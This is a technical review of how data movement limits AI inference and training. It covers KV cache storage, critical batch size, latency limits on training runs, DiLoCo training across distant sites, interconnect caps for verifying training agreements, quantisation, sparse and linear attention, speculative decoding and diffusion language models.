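*HBF Sucks* (2026) describes moving KV caches to solid-state drives as standard practice, but reloading them doesn't always save time. *Tutti* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on texts of 64,000 tokens, with three quarters of each text already cached. The cache for each text was about 6 GB, which the two drives used in the test could in theory have read in 0.2 seconds. But reloading it was slower than recomputing it with recent software. Serving programs scatter the cache over many small blocks, which solid-state drives read inefficiently, and the GPU was idle more than 70% of the time.

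Results also differ between GPUs. *EfficientAgent* (2026) found that keeping caches in host memory made coding agents faster on an RTX 3090 but slower on an H800. The H800 has much more arithmetic speed relative to its bus bandwidth, so recomputing a cache takes less time compared with loading it. On an H20, keeping caches in host memory made no difference at first, because other agents' caches filled that memory before the first agent returned. In a replay of the same work, quadrupling host memory cut the total time by 39%.

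Since the pauses are often long, the server can reload the cache during them. *TripleKV* (2026) predicts when each tool will finish and starts moving the cache from the drive to host memory before then. It found that most tool calls last long enough for this read to finish.

### When storage becomes the bottleneck

Long agent sessions require loading a lot of cached data but little new arithmetic. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on coding sessions recorded at DeepSeek that averaged 157 turns. A typical turn had 32,700 tokens of context but added only 429, so the server could reuse 98.7% of the cache. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the server had to load about 22 GB of cache for every thousand trillion operations of prefill.

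Eight H100s can do about 16 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second and would need roughly 350 GB/s from storage to run at full speed. A standard server has one network card for storage, which carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, enough to run the GPUs at about a seventh of their peak. Wu and colleagues calculate that the ratio of input and output bandwidth to arithmetic speed fell 14.4-fold between NVIDIA's Ampere and Blackwell generations, so newer servers are worse balanced for this work.

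Many providers run prefill and decode on separate servers. Normally, the prefill servers load all the old caches, which saturates their storage cards while those of the decode servers are almost idle. DualPath uses both sets of cards by letting a decode server read a cache into its host memory and pass it to a prefill server over the network that links the GPUs. That network has eight 400-gigabit cards per server and gives the model's own messages priority. A scheduler sends each read to the side with the shorter queue.

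DualPath raised throughput by up to 1.87 times in batch work and let the servers handle 1.96 times as many agents on average in live service. With one prefill and one decode server, it performed about as well as the old system with two prefill servers and one decode server. This supports the diagnosis because both systems could load caches through two storage cards. Wu and colleagues also ran 48,000 agents on 1,152 GPUs in nearly the same time as 2,000 agents on 48 GPUs. However, their agents never paused for tools, and real pauses would leave more caches waiting in storage.

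DualPath doesn't speed up decode, but reloading the cache could still limit a fast agent. If Llama 3 70B ran one of these sessions and reloaded its cache over a 50 GB/s card at every turn, the loading would take 34 seconds in total. The session's 27,600 output tokens take 8.5 minutes at 54 tokens per second, so the loading hardly matters. At 750 tokens per second they take 37 seconds, and loading would nearly double that time. An operator could avoid this by leaving the cache in HBM during the pauses, but it could then serve fewer agents.

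In January, NVIDIA (2026) announced a storage system for KV caches, which it now sells as CMX. It adds a layer of shared flash between each server's drives and the data centre's general storage. A group of racks can store petabytes of cache there, and the BlueField-4 processors that manage the traffic each have an 800-gigabit connection, or 100 GB/s. Software moves a cache back to host memory or HBM before decode needs it. The system omits much of the copying and checking that protects ordinary files, since a server can recompute a lost cache. NVIDIA claims up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage, but its announcement describes no test behind that figure.

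Flash drives can also wear out, because their cells survive a limited number of writes. *Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates from two day-long records of Claude Code use that the sessions would generate 81 to 240 TB of KV cache a day, depending on the model. Even 240 TB a day averages only 2.8 GB/s, but Irawan and colleagues calculate that the drives would reach their rated write limit in 0.2 to 0.4 years, despite a five-year warranty. Writes don't wear out hard disks in the same way, but it would take far more hard disks to match the flash drives' bandwidth, and heavy reading shortens their lives too.

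Many recent models combine ordinary attention with layers that keep only a short summary of the text. The server needs an old summary only once, for the next turn, so Gandalf keeps it in host memory when it can and reserves the drives for data that later turns will reuse. This made the drives last 7.3 times longer on average, with almost no loss of reusable cache.

A smaller cache reduces both wear and loading time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) names storage and data transfer among the main obstacles to cheaper agents. Its model stores 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole text, compared with about 328,000 for Llama 3 70B. At 890 bytes per token, a 50 GB/s storage card could load that part of the cache for a million tokens in 18 milliseconds.

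## Data movement as a limit on training

Training resembles prefill because all of the text exists from the start. The machine can work on millions of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. But thousands of chips have to share their results after every batch, and they can't start the next batch until they finish sharing.

### Gradient exchange

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token in a batch of text. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradient, one number per weight that measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. The optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The two passes together take about six operations per weight per token, three times as many as the forward pass alone.

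Developers spread this work over more chips through data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, process different parts of the batch and average their gradients in an all-reduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic for Llama 3 405B. Its gradients take up 810 GB at 16 bits, and a training step lasted about 6.2 seconds, so each group of 128 H100s had to send and receive 131 GB per second. That is about 1 GB/s per chip, a small fraction of the 50 GB/s that an H100's network link can carry.

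A larger run is harder because it uses more training text as well as a larger model. To finish in the same time, the developer has to process more text per step or shorten each step.

### The critical batch size

Doubling the batch halves the number of steps only if each step makes twice as much progress. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and more text makes the estimate more precise. Once the estimate is good, further text adds little. The critical batch size is the batch size at which the returns start to fall off quickly.

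Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A training step with a batch one-tenth of the critical size achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement, a step at the critical size achieves 50%, and a step at ten times the critical size achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the improvement per step by 5.5 and the second by only 1.8, although each requires ten times as much arithmetic.

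The critical batch size grows as models improve, because it takes more text to detect the remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the 1/6 power of the computing used for training. DeepSeek researchers found a power of 0.33, but many of their models had trained on more text than is optimal for their size. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a result for a model with 302 million weights, whose critical batch size rose with the 0.47 power of the amount of training text. If developers increase text and weights in proportion, as the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight implies, this is roughly the 0.23 power of computing, which is between the other two estimates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites further evidence that most of the growth comes from the amount of text.

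The critical batch size also changes during a training run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

### The limits for a three-month run

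Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a training run could get before data movement limited it. They modelled a network made only of large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in a language model. Their simulator searches for the fastest way to divide the work by batch, layer width, layer order and expert, given the speeds of the chips and links.

If training must finish within three months, a larger run needs more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of every multiplication and has to move more data per operation. In simulations of H100s in servers of eight, utilisation (the share of arithmetic capacity in use) falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models.

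A developer can go past this point by paying for chips that sit idle part of the time. Where bandwidth is the limit, utilisation is typically inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, which is the worse of the two, eight times as many chips do four times as much work.

Latency sets a firmer limit. Each layer in the model has two multiplications in sequence, and the chips perform them once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. If t is the shortest possible delay for a multiplication and the communication that goes with it:

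shortest time per step = 4 × layers × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take t as 9 microseconds, about half for starting and finishing a multiplication on the GPU and the rest for the network. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, so at most 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train 440 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight. This training run would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations and is the largest that could fit into three months with any number of chips.

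This latency wall is approximate because it depends on the squares of the batch size, number of layers, delay and duration. Halving the delay or doubling the duration would allow a run four times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty at one or two orders of magnitude.

### Ways past the limits

The simulator also shows how far better hardware would move the point where utilisation falls:

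| Hardware | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Fast NVLink connections between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

*Operations in a three-month training run.*

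Either improvement alone helps much less than both together. A tenfold cut in delays may also be close to the limit of current technology, since the remaining delays would be at most several times as long as a single DRAM access.

Changes to the model or the training method could help more. Wider models with fewer layers need fewer sequential operations, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality is lost. Larger batches reduce the number of steps. If the critical batch size scales with DeepSeek's exponent of 0.33, the simulated utilisation limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Using the intermediate result from *Power Lines* in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simpler formula gives about 3 × 10²⁹, but that extrapolates a long way from a very small model.

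When the paper appeared, the largest training run had used around 10²⁶ operations, and that record had been growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026, a tenth of the H100 limit. This is only a projection, because developers rarely publish how much computing their largest models used.

The networks of 2026 have also raised the bandwidth limit. Each of the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack has 200 GB/s to exchange data with GPUs in other racks, compared with 50 GB/s for an H100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, which treats each server as one large chip, gives a bandwidth limit of more than 10³¹ operations for these racks, assuming that each GPU does arithmetic five times as fast as an H100. Latency would therefore reduce utilisation first, at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Cost would probably limit training sooner, since even 10³⁰ operations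 would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Real clusters will do worse than this, because the model leaves out chip failures and most of the effects of network layout. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) reports that network design and congestion now matter to operators as much as power, cooling and chip supply.

### Training across distant sites

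Bandwidth between data centres in different cities is far lower than between the chips inside each one. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, works within this limit by exchanging data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the total change in its weights. A second optimiser combines the changes from all the sites and returns an updated model. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic 500-fold, but each exchange is as large as before.

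Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the model into 24 parts and exchange one part per step to spread out the traffic between sites. The sites keep training while the data is on its way, and the program that merges their changes doesn't wait for slow sites. Douillard (2026) reports in the announcement of this work, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that eight simulated data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, compared with 198 for conventional training.

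The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The announcement says this was over 20 times faster than conventional methods. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team did not try to give the conventional method more than the minimum available bandwidth.

The loss of quality was small. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in eight separate groups, averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for conventional training. In a smaller model, sixteen groups did about as well as eight on text but scored four points lower on images. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo even beat conventional training at 4 and 10 billion weights, with over 100 times less communication.

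DiLoCo did less well in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), which tried it on a small open-source chatbot. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, the model was already worse after its initial training. They found no such gap in their own models, and further training for chat and reasoning didn't reveal a consistent one.

Sites can save more bandwidth by rounding the numbers they send. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, although its average score on image tests fell from 36.6% to 34.4%. With 2 bits, the error rose by 32% and the model could hardly do the image tests.

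These experiments used models far smaller than the largest of 2026. DiLoCo also reduces only the gradient exchange. In very large runs, much of the traffic comes from splitting individual layers across chips, and that splitting still has to happen within each site. Each site still runs its steps in sequence, so DiLoCo doesn't remove the latency wall by itself.

### Failures and checkpoints

In conventional training, one broken chip can stop the whole run. Developers protect against this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's working data. A checkpoint holds about three numbers per weight, or 2.4 TB for Llama 3 405B at two bytes per number. After a failure, the chips load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps done since it was saved.

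If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated how much of the cluster's time would go into useful work:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all chips stop | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |

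Douillard's announcement compares 88% with 27%, but the fairer comparison is with 58%, because conventional systems that continue with fewer chips already exist.

Checkpoints are harder to save when groups train independently, because the groups are at different steps and some updates are still travelling between them. Decoupled DiLoCo saves checkpoints without pausing training. The merging program saves its own state and attaches a marker to its next messages, and each group saves its state when the marker arrives. The merging program also stores any updates that the groups sent before receiving the marker, so that it can replay them after a restart.

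A group that has been offline for a long time copies its weights and optimiser data from a healthy group instead. For a model with 12 billion weights, that is about 72 GB, which takes two minutes to copy at 5 gigabits per second. The other groups keep training in the meantime.

### Capping links to verify that chips are not training

Governments might one day agree to ban training runs above a certain size, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre's chips into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. A pod could still serve a model to users, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could hardly exchange the gradients needed to train a model across pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

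*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit the connections between chips. The permanent one groups chips into pods with fixed membership, and the adjustable one caps the number of linked chips or their total bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart based their cap on Llama 3 405B. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so a pod of 128 could read about 40,000. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 KB/s for this. Conventional training needs 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much. They assumed that a cheater could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the training requirement to 13.1 MB/s.

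They suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. Each compressed exchange of 8.1 GB would then take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes, which would make training roughly 100 times slower. A cheater could instead try putting different layers of the model in different pods, which is called pipeline parallelism. Even with a model designed for this and 100-fold compression, the pods could process only about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training.

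Loading Llama 3 405B through the capped link would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that allows fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and list several other difficulties:

- The text estimate extrapolates from 16 GPUs to 128, and larger pods may process more tokens per GPU.
- Better methods of distributed training could require a lower cap, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that they will close the gap completely.
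- Images, audio and video may need more bandwidth than the cap allows.
- Operators could hide a radio or another secret link in a pod, so it may need shielding.

Later results suggest that the allowance for evasion was generous. Decoupled DiLoCo's bandwidth of 0.84 gigabits per second (about 105 MB/s) is eight times the assumed 13.1 MB/s, and compressing the exchanges to 2 bits made model quality collapse. More elaborate compression might do better.

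In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher, tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 1 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while serving text needed about 10 KB/s. DiLoCo, exchanging data every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s were still easy to detect. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the software's reports.

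Their results also show that a cap of 125 KB/s may be too low. Generating images on this tiny cluster produced peaks of 700 KB/s, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a cap of 1 MB/s. They estimate that 72 recent GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, could need 1.4 MB/s for text alone. A 1.4 MB/s cap would slow Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical 13.1 MB/s training run only about ninefold. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap.

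Both pairs of researchers warn that how well the method works depends on how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Much of the computing therefore goes into producing text, which the cap allows. The pods would still need new weights after each round of learning. Those weights could arrive only during the fast transfers, so the rules for when operators may use the switch would matter as much as the cap.

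## Algorithms that move fewer bytes per token

The speed limit for decode depends on the algorithm as well as the hardware. Developers can store a model's weights in fewer bits, have it read only some of them, shrink its KV cache, or get several tokens out of each pass through the model. Each of these changes a term in the same formula:

time per token = ((weights read + KV cache read) / bandwidth + delays) / tokens per pass

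Davies and colleagues expected speeds far above 10,000 tokens per second to require new algorithms, but existing algorithms already raise today's limits substantially.

### Lower-precision weights

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB and fits on a single H100. At that GPU's memory bandwidth, reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds instead of 42, so the limit for one stream rises from 24 to 96 tokens per second.

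Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so groups of weights share a scale that stretches those values to the right range. *ReSET* (2026) describes NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, which uses groups of 16. Each group's scale takes another 8 bits, so the format averages 4.5 bits per weight. Converting the weights back takes extra arithmetic, but a single stream leaves the arithmetic units idle anyway.

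GPTQ limits the damage from rounding by adjusting the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the errors made so far. Patel and Singh report that it can process a model with 175 billion weights in a few GPU-hours. For Llama 2 70B, Chowdhury reports that rounding raises perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by less than 0.1 at 8 bits, 0.2 to 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.7 to 0.8 at 2 bits.

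*K2-Horizon* (2026) tested 4-bit weights on a model with 375 billion weights. The average score on three benchmarks hardly fell when the activations, the intermediate results that the weights multiply, stayed at 8 or 16 bits. It fell by 0.74 points when the activations also had 4 bits. The developers released that version anyway, because Blackwell GPUs use their fast 4-bit arithmetic only when both the weights and the activations have 4 bits. A single stream gains little from faster arithmetic, so someone who wants one quick answer could keep the activations at 8 or 16 bits and get nearly all of the speed without that loss.

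Benchmark scores drop more for smaller models. In a common 4-bit format, *K2-Horizon*'s model with 7 billion weights lost 2.1 points, and its model with 3.7 billion lost 6.9. These benchmarks used short texts, but *ReSET* warns that rounding errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

Developers can also remove some of the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs support a pattern in which two of every four weights are zero, and Chowdhury counts this as halving the bytes even after 4-bit quantisation. However, each remaining weight also needs 2 bits to record its position, so four weights take up 12 bits instead of 16, a saving of a quarter.

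### Reading only some of the weights

Mixture-of-experts models save more memory traffic than quantisation does. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model that has 552 billion weights, not counting its lookup tables, and uses 16 billion of them per token in decode. At 4 bits per weight, it would read 8 GB per token, compared with 276 GB if it used every weight. A Rubin GPU could read 8 GB 2,400 times a second, but 276 GB only 70 times.

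Ma and Patterson note that mixture-of-experts designs let developers build larger and better models with only modestly more training, but these models need more memory and more communication between chips.

As in the batching example, the saving shrinks when several tokens pass through the model together, but it shrinks less for neighbouring tokens in one text than for tokens from separate requests. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Lan, 2026) recorded which experts several models used on Wikipedia articles. Qwen3-30B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and on average a token shared 48% of its experts with the previous token, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Eight consecutive tokens needed about 28 different experts per layer, compared with 52 if the experts were chosen at random.

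### Smaller KV caches

With 4-bit weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B would read 42.9 GB of KV cache for each new token, more than the 35 GB of weights.

Llama 3 70B already shrinks its cache by a factor of eight by sharing keys and values among attention heads. Sharing a single set among all 64 heads would shrink it by a factor of 64, but Chowdhury finds that this starts to hurt quality in large models. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector and reconstructs them when needed. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for Llama 3 70B, and its cache for 128,000 tokens is 9.2 GB. The reconstruction requires extra arithmetic, but a processor generating a single stream has ample unused capacity for it.

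Linear attention keeps no record of individual tokens. Each layer has a table S of fixed size and adds every new token to it:

new S = old S + φ(k) vᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and φ is a simple function. The layer multiplies S by φ of the current query to get its output, so the amount it reads doesn't grow with the text. *HYPIC* (2026) gives the sizes for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in which 30 of the 40 layers work this way. At 128,000 tokens, each linear layer stores 1 MiB and each ordinary layer stores 256 MiB. The whole cache is only four times smaller than if all 40 layers used ordinary attention, because the ten ordinary layers account for nearly all of it.

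Developers keep those ten layers to preserve quality, because a fixed table can't hold every detail of a long text. *KVBuffer* (2026) reports that models with only simple linear attention are worse at finding facts in long texts. Some models use fewer ordinary layers. Ring-2.5-1T has one for every seven linear layers, which cuts the cache about eightfold, and its latent attention cuts it another 4.5-fold. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) puts the combined saving at about 36-fold.

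Sparse attention caches the whole text but reads only the entries that look most relevant to the current token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines it with compressed entries. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size it would be with eight ordinary 16-bit key-value heads, as in Llama 3 70B. The same reduction would shrink Llama's cache from 328 GB to about 7 GB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares one cache among several layers and lets later layers reuse the entries that earlier layers selected.

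Quantisation works on the cache too. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) stored it in 4 bits and lost about 0.4 points on average with two Qwen3 models. But the standard 4-bit method severely degraded reinforcement learning on long reasoning texts. Chowdhury explains that errors in the keys are more harmful than errors in the values, because they can direct attention to the wrong tokens. Deleting entries that have attracted little attention is even riskier, because the model can't recover them if the conversation returns to them.

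A smaller cache speeds up only the attention step. *RefineKV* (2026) made that step 7.6 times faster by skipping parts of the cache, but decoding overall became only 1.66 times faster. By Amdahl's law, attention must have originally taken about 46% of decoding time, so even instant attention would have made decoding only about 1.8 times faster.

The linear layers' tables can also become a bottleneck, because each request has its own set, which the chip reads and updates for every token. *SketchSSM* (2026) found that linear attention took 42% to 75% of decode time in three recent hybrid models at the largest batch size.

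### FlashAttention and other fused kernels

Attention also produces large intermediate results. In prefill, each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which for 128,000 tokens at two bytes per score makes a 33 GB table. Older software wrote this table to HBM, read it back to apply the softmax, then wrote the result and read that back too.

FlashAttention fuses these steps into one kernel that never stores the whole table. It works through the text in blocks small enough for the chip's SRAM. The softmax needs the sum over all scores, which isn't available until the last block, so the kernel keeps a running sum and a running blend of the values. When a block contains a higher score than any before it, the kernel rescales both. The result is the same as with ordinary attention, apart from rounding, so quality doesn't drop. Chowdhury reports that prefill becomes five to seven times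 faster on an H100.

Decode gains much less from avoiding the table. A single new token has only 256 KB of scores per head, while each set of keys and values is 66 MB and has to come from HBM either way. The megakernels described earlier do help decode, and they extend the same idea from attention to the whole model.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the weights. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, pair the large model with a small draft model:

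1. The draft model writes k tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model processes all k together, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities for each position and for the one after the last.
3. The software accepts the drafted tokens in order until it rejects one.
4. It replaces the rejected token using the large model's probabilities. If it has accepted all k, it adds one more token.

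Every pass therefore produces at least one token. Suppose the software accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others. The first one counts with probability a, the second with probability a², because the first must also survive, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is about 3.4 tokens. Longer drafts can't raise it above 1 / (1 − a), which is five tokens here.

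The text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, while the large model gives each 50%. The software accepts every "dog" but only five sevenths of the "cats", so it outputs "cat" 50% of the time and "dog" 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases it rejects a "cat" and writes "dog" instead, which raises "dog" to 50% as well.

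If q(x) is the draft model's probability for a token x and p(x) is the large model's, the software accepts x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)). The chance of drafting and accepting x is then min(p(x), q(x)). After a rejection, the software picks a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) is higher than q(x), with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x). This adds the missing p(x) − q(x) to the probability of each of those tokens, so every token's total probability is p(x). A poor draft model makes the method slower but doesn't change the distribution of the output.

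The drafts take time as well. If one draft step takes a fraction c of the time of a large pass, then:

speed-up = tokens per pass / (1 + kc)

In experiments by Leviathan and colleagues, each step of the draft model took less than 5% as long as a step of the large model, and speculative decoding made a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion weights run two to three times faster. The method wastes some arithmetic on rejected tokens. If the draft model proposes five tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model does 1.63 times as many operations per token as it would without drafting.

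An acceptance rate of 0.8 is optimistic for an ordinary small model. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a draft model of 1 billion weights with a model of 7 billion and measured an average acceptance rate of 0.54 over nearly 100,000 drafted tokens. At that rate, drafting four tokens at a time would yield 2.1 tokens per pass.

Multi-token prediction aims to improve the guesses by training a small extra component to predict several tokens ahead, usually from the large model's own intermediate results, which give it more information than a separate draft model has. This component usually proposes tokens and the main model checks them (*Beneath the Tokens*, 2026). According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, the best current methods get three to six tokens per pass with drafts of eight tokens. Google's Gemma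 4 26B gained less from multi-token prediction, going from 204 to 303 tokens per second on an H100.

Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, and those are harder to speed up with speculative decoding. Checking eight tokens with Mixtral would require 3.5 times as much expert data as checking one if experts were chosen at random. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured about three times as much on mathematical problems. In Lan's Qwen3 recordings, eight tokens need 3.4 times as many experts as one. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, checking eight tokens yields 4.2 output tokens, so the expert data read per output token falls by only about a sixth.

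In practice, there may be no saving. Lan found that three common programs process each token's experts separately on such short passes, even when two tokens share an expert. On an Apple M4 Max, ordinary decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 test prompts. Lan then changed the programs to read each expert only once, but the new kernels used memory bandwidth less efficiently. They were faster only for passes of at least five to eight tokens, and in some cases they were never faster.

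Other results are more encouraging for speculative decoding on mixture-of-experts models. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that estimates based only on expert data overstate how long the checking pass takes, especially in models with many small experts. Fixed delays probably explain part of the difference, since most of them occur whether the pass checks one token or five. *MoESD* (2025) points out that a medium-sized batch already needs nearly all of the experts, so drafted tokens add little to the data that must be read.

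Erdil estimates that speculative decoding with an acceptance rate of 0.8 raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3 405B, at the same cost per token.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes a whole block of tokens together and then revises it. In training, developers replace some tokens in a text with blanks or random tokens, and the model learns to restore the originals. To write, it starts from a block of only blanks or random tokens. Each pass predicts every position, and the software keeps the model's most confident predictions. The number of passes depends on how much revision the text needs rather than on the text's length.

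Most current diffusion language models generate long texts block by block. This also lets them keep a KV cache of the finished blocks, as autoregressive models do (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*).

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B to write text in blocks of 256 tokens. A block takes about 12 passes, plus one to store its keys and values, so each pass yields about 20 tokens. A pass takes 13.6 milliseconds on an H100 with 8-bit numbers, nearly three times as long as a Gemma 4 pass, partly because the 256 positions together use about 84 experts per layer instead of eight. DiffusionGemma generates 1,456 tokens per second, seven times the speed of Gemma 4 and 4.8 times the speed of Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction.

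The following table averages the report's scores on seven tests of mathematics, science and programming. The time is the average length of an answer, including any reasoning, divided by the output speed. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from the company Inception. Google measured its speed through a public service, on unknown hardware.

| Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per answer | Average score |
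|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 303 | 7,207 | 23.8 s | 89.3 |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 303 | 1,816 | 6.0 s | 83.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 1,479 | 4,001 | 2.7 s | 80.8 |
| DiffusionGemma, without reasoning | 1,512 | 829 | 0.5 s | 72.6 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 600 | 3,882 | 6.5 s | 86.4 |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 547 | 1,222 | 2.2 s | 81.4 |

DiffusionGemma's speed advantage is smaller at similar quality. Gemma 4 without reasoning scored three points higher than DiffusionGemma with reasoning and took 2.2 times as long. The quality gap was largest on hard problems. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3, while on simple school mathematics they scored almost the same.

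Most of the loss comes from writing in parallel. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, and it then averages 86.3 with reasoning on the same seven tests. When the model chooses several tokens in the same pass, it chooses each without taking the others into account, so they may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", a mixture of "she sells" and "they sell". More passes allow more corrections but take more time. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), a small model writing 512 tokens was 17 times as fast as an ordinary model when it used 16 passes, but only 1.06 times as fast when it used 256. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore recommends publishing a curve of quality against speed instead of a single figure.

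Kuleshov, a co-founder of Inception, and colleagues put Mercury's speed at over 1,000 tokens per second per user, well above the 600 that Google measured for Mercury 2. They acknowledge that nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model on the scale of the largest ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the loss of quality would shrink or grow at that scale.

### Which gains multiply and which compete

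The gains from methods that change different terms of the formula can multiply. The table shows the limit for Llama 3 70B on one H100 with a 128,000-token text, leaving out the scales, the draft model and all delays. The first row again assumes that the model fits in memory.

| Version | Weights per pass | KV cache per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 140 GB | 43 GB | 18 |
| 4-bit weights | 35 GB | 43 GB | 43 |
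| 4-bit weights and cache | 35 GB | 11 GB | 73 |
| The same, with 3.4 tokens per pass | 35 GB | 11 GB | 246 |

Quantising the weights alone gives a factor of 2.4 instead of four, because the cache then accounts for most of the bytes moved. In a similar calculation by Chowdhury for 32 shorter conversations, the main bottleneck also switched between weights and cache as each improvement was added.

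Speculation and batching compete because both use idle arithmetic units. In Chowdhury's example, adding speculation to the other savings raises the arithmetic intensity to about 400 operations per byte, above the H100's ridge point of 295, so checking more drafts takes more time. Diffusion has the same problem. DiffusionGemma's throughput advantage over Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction disappears at around 32 simultaneous users.

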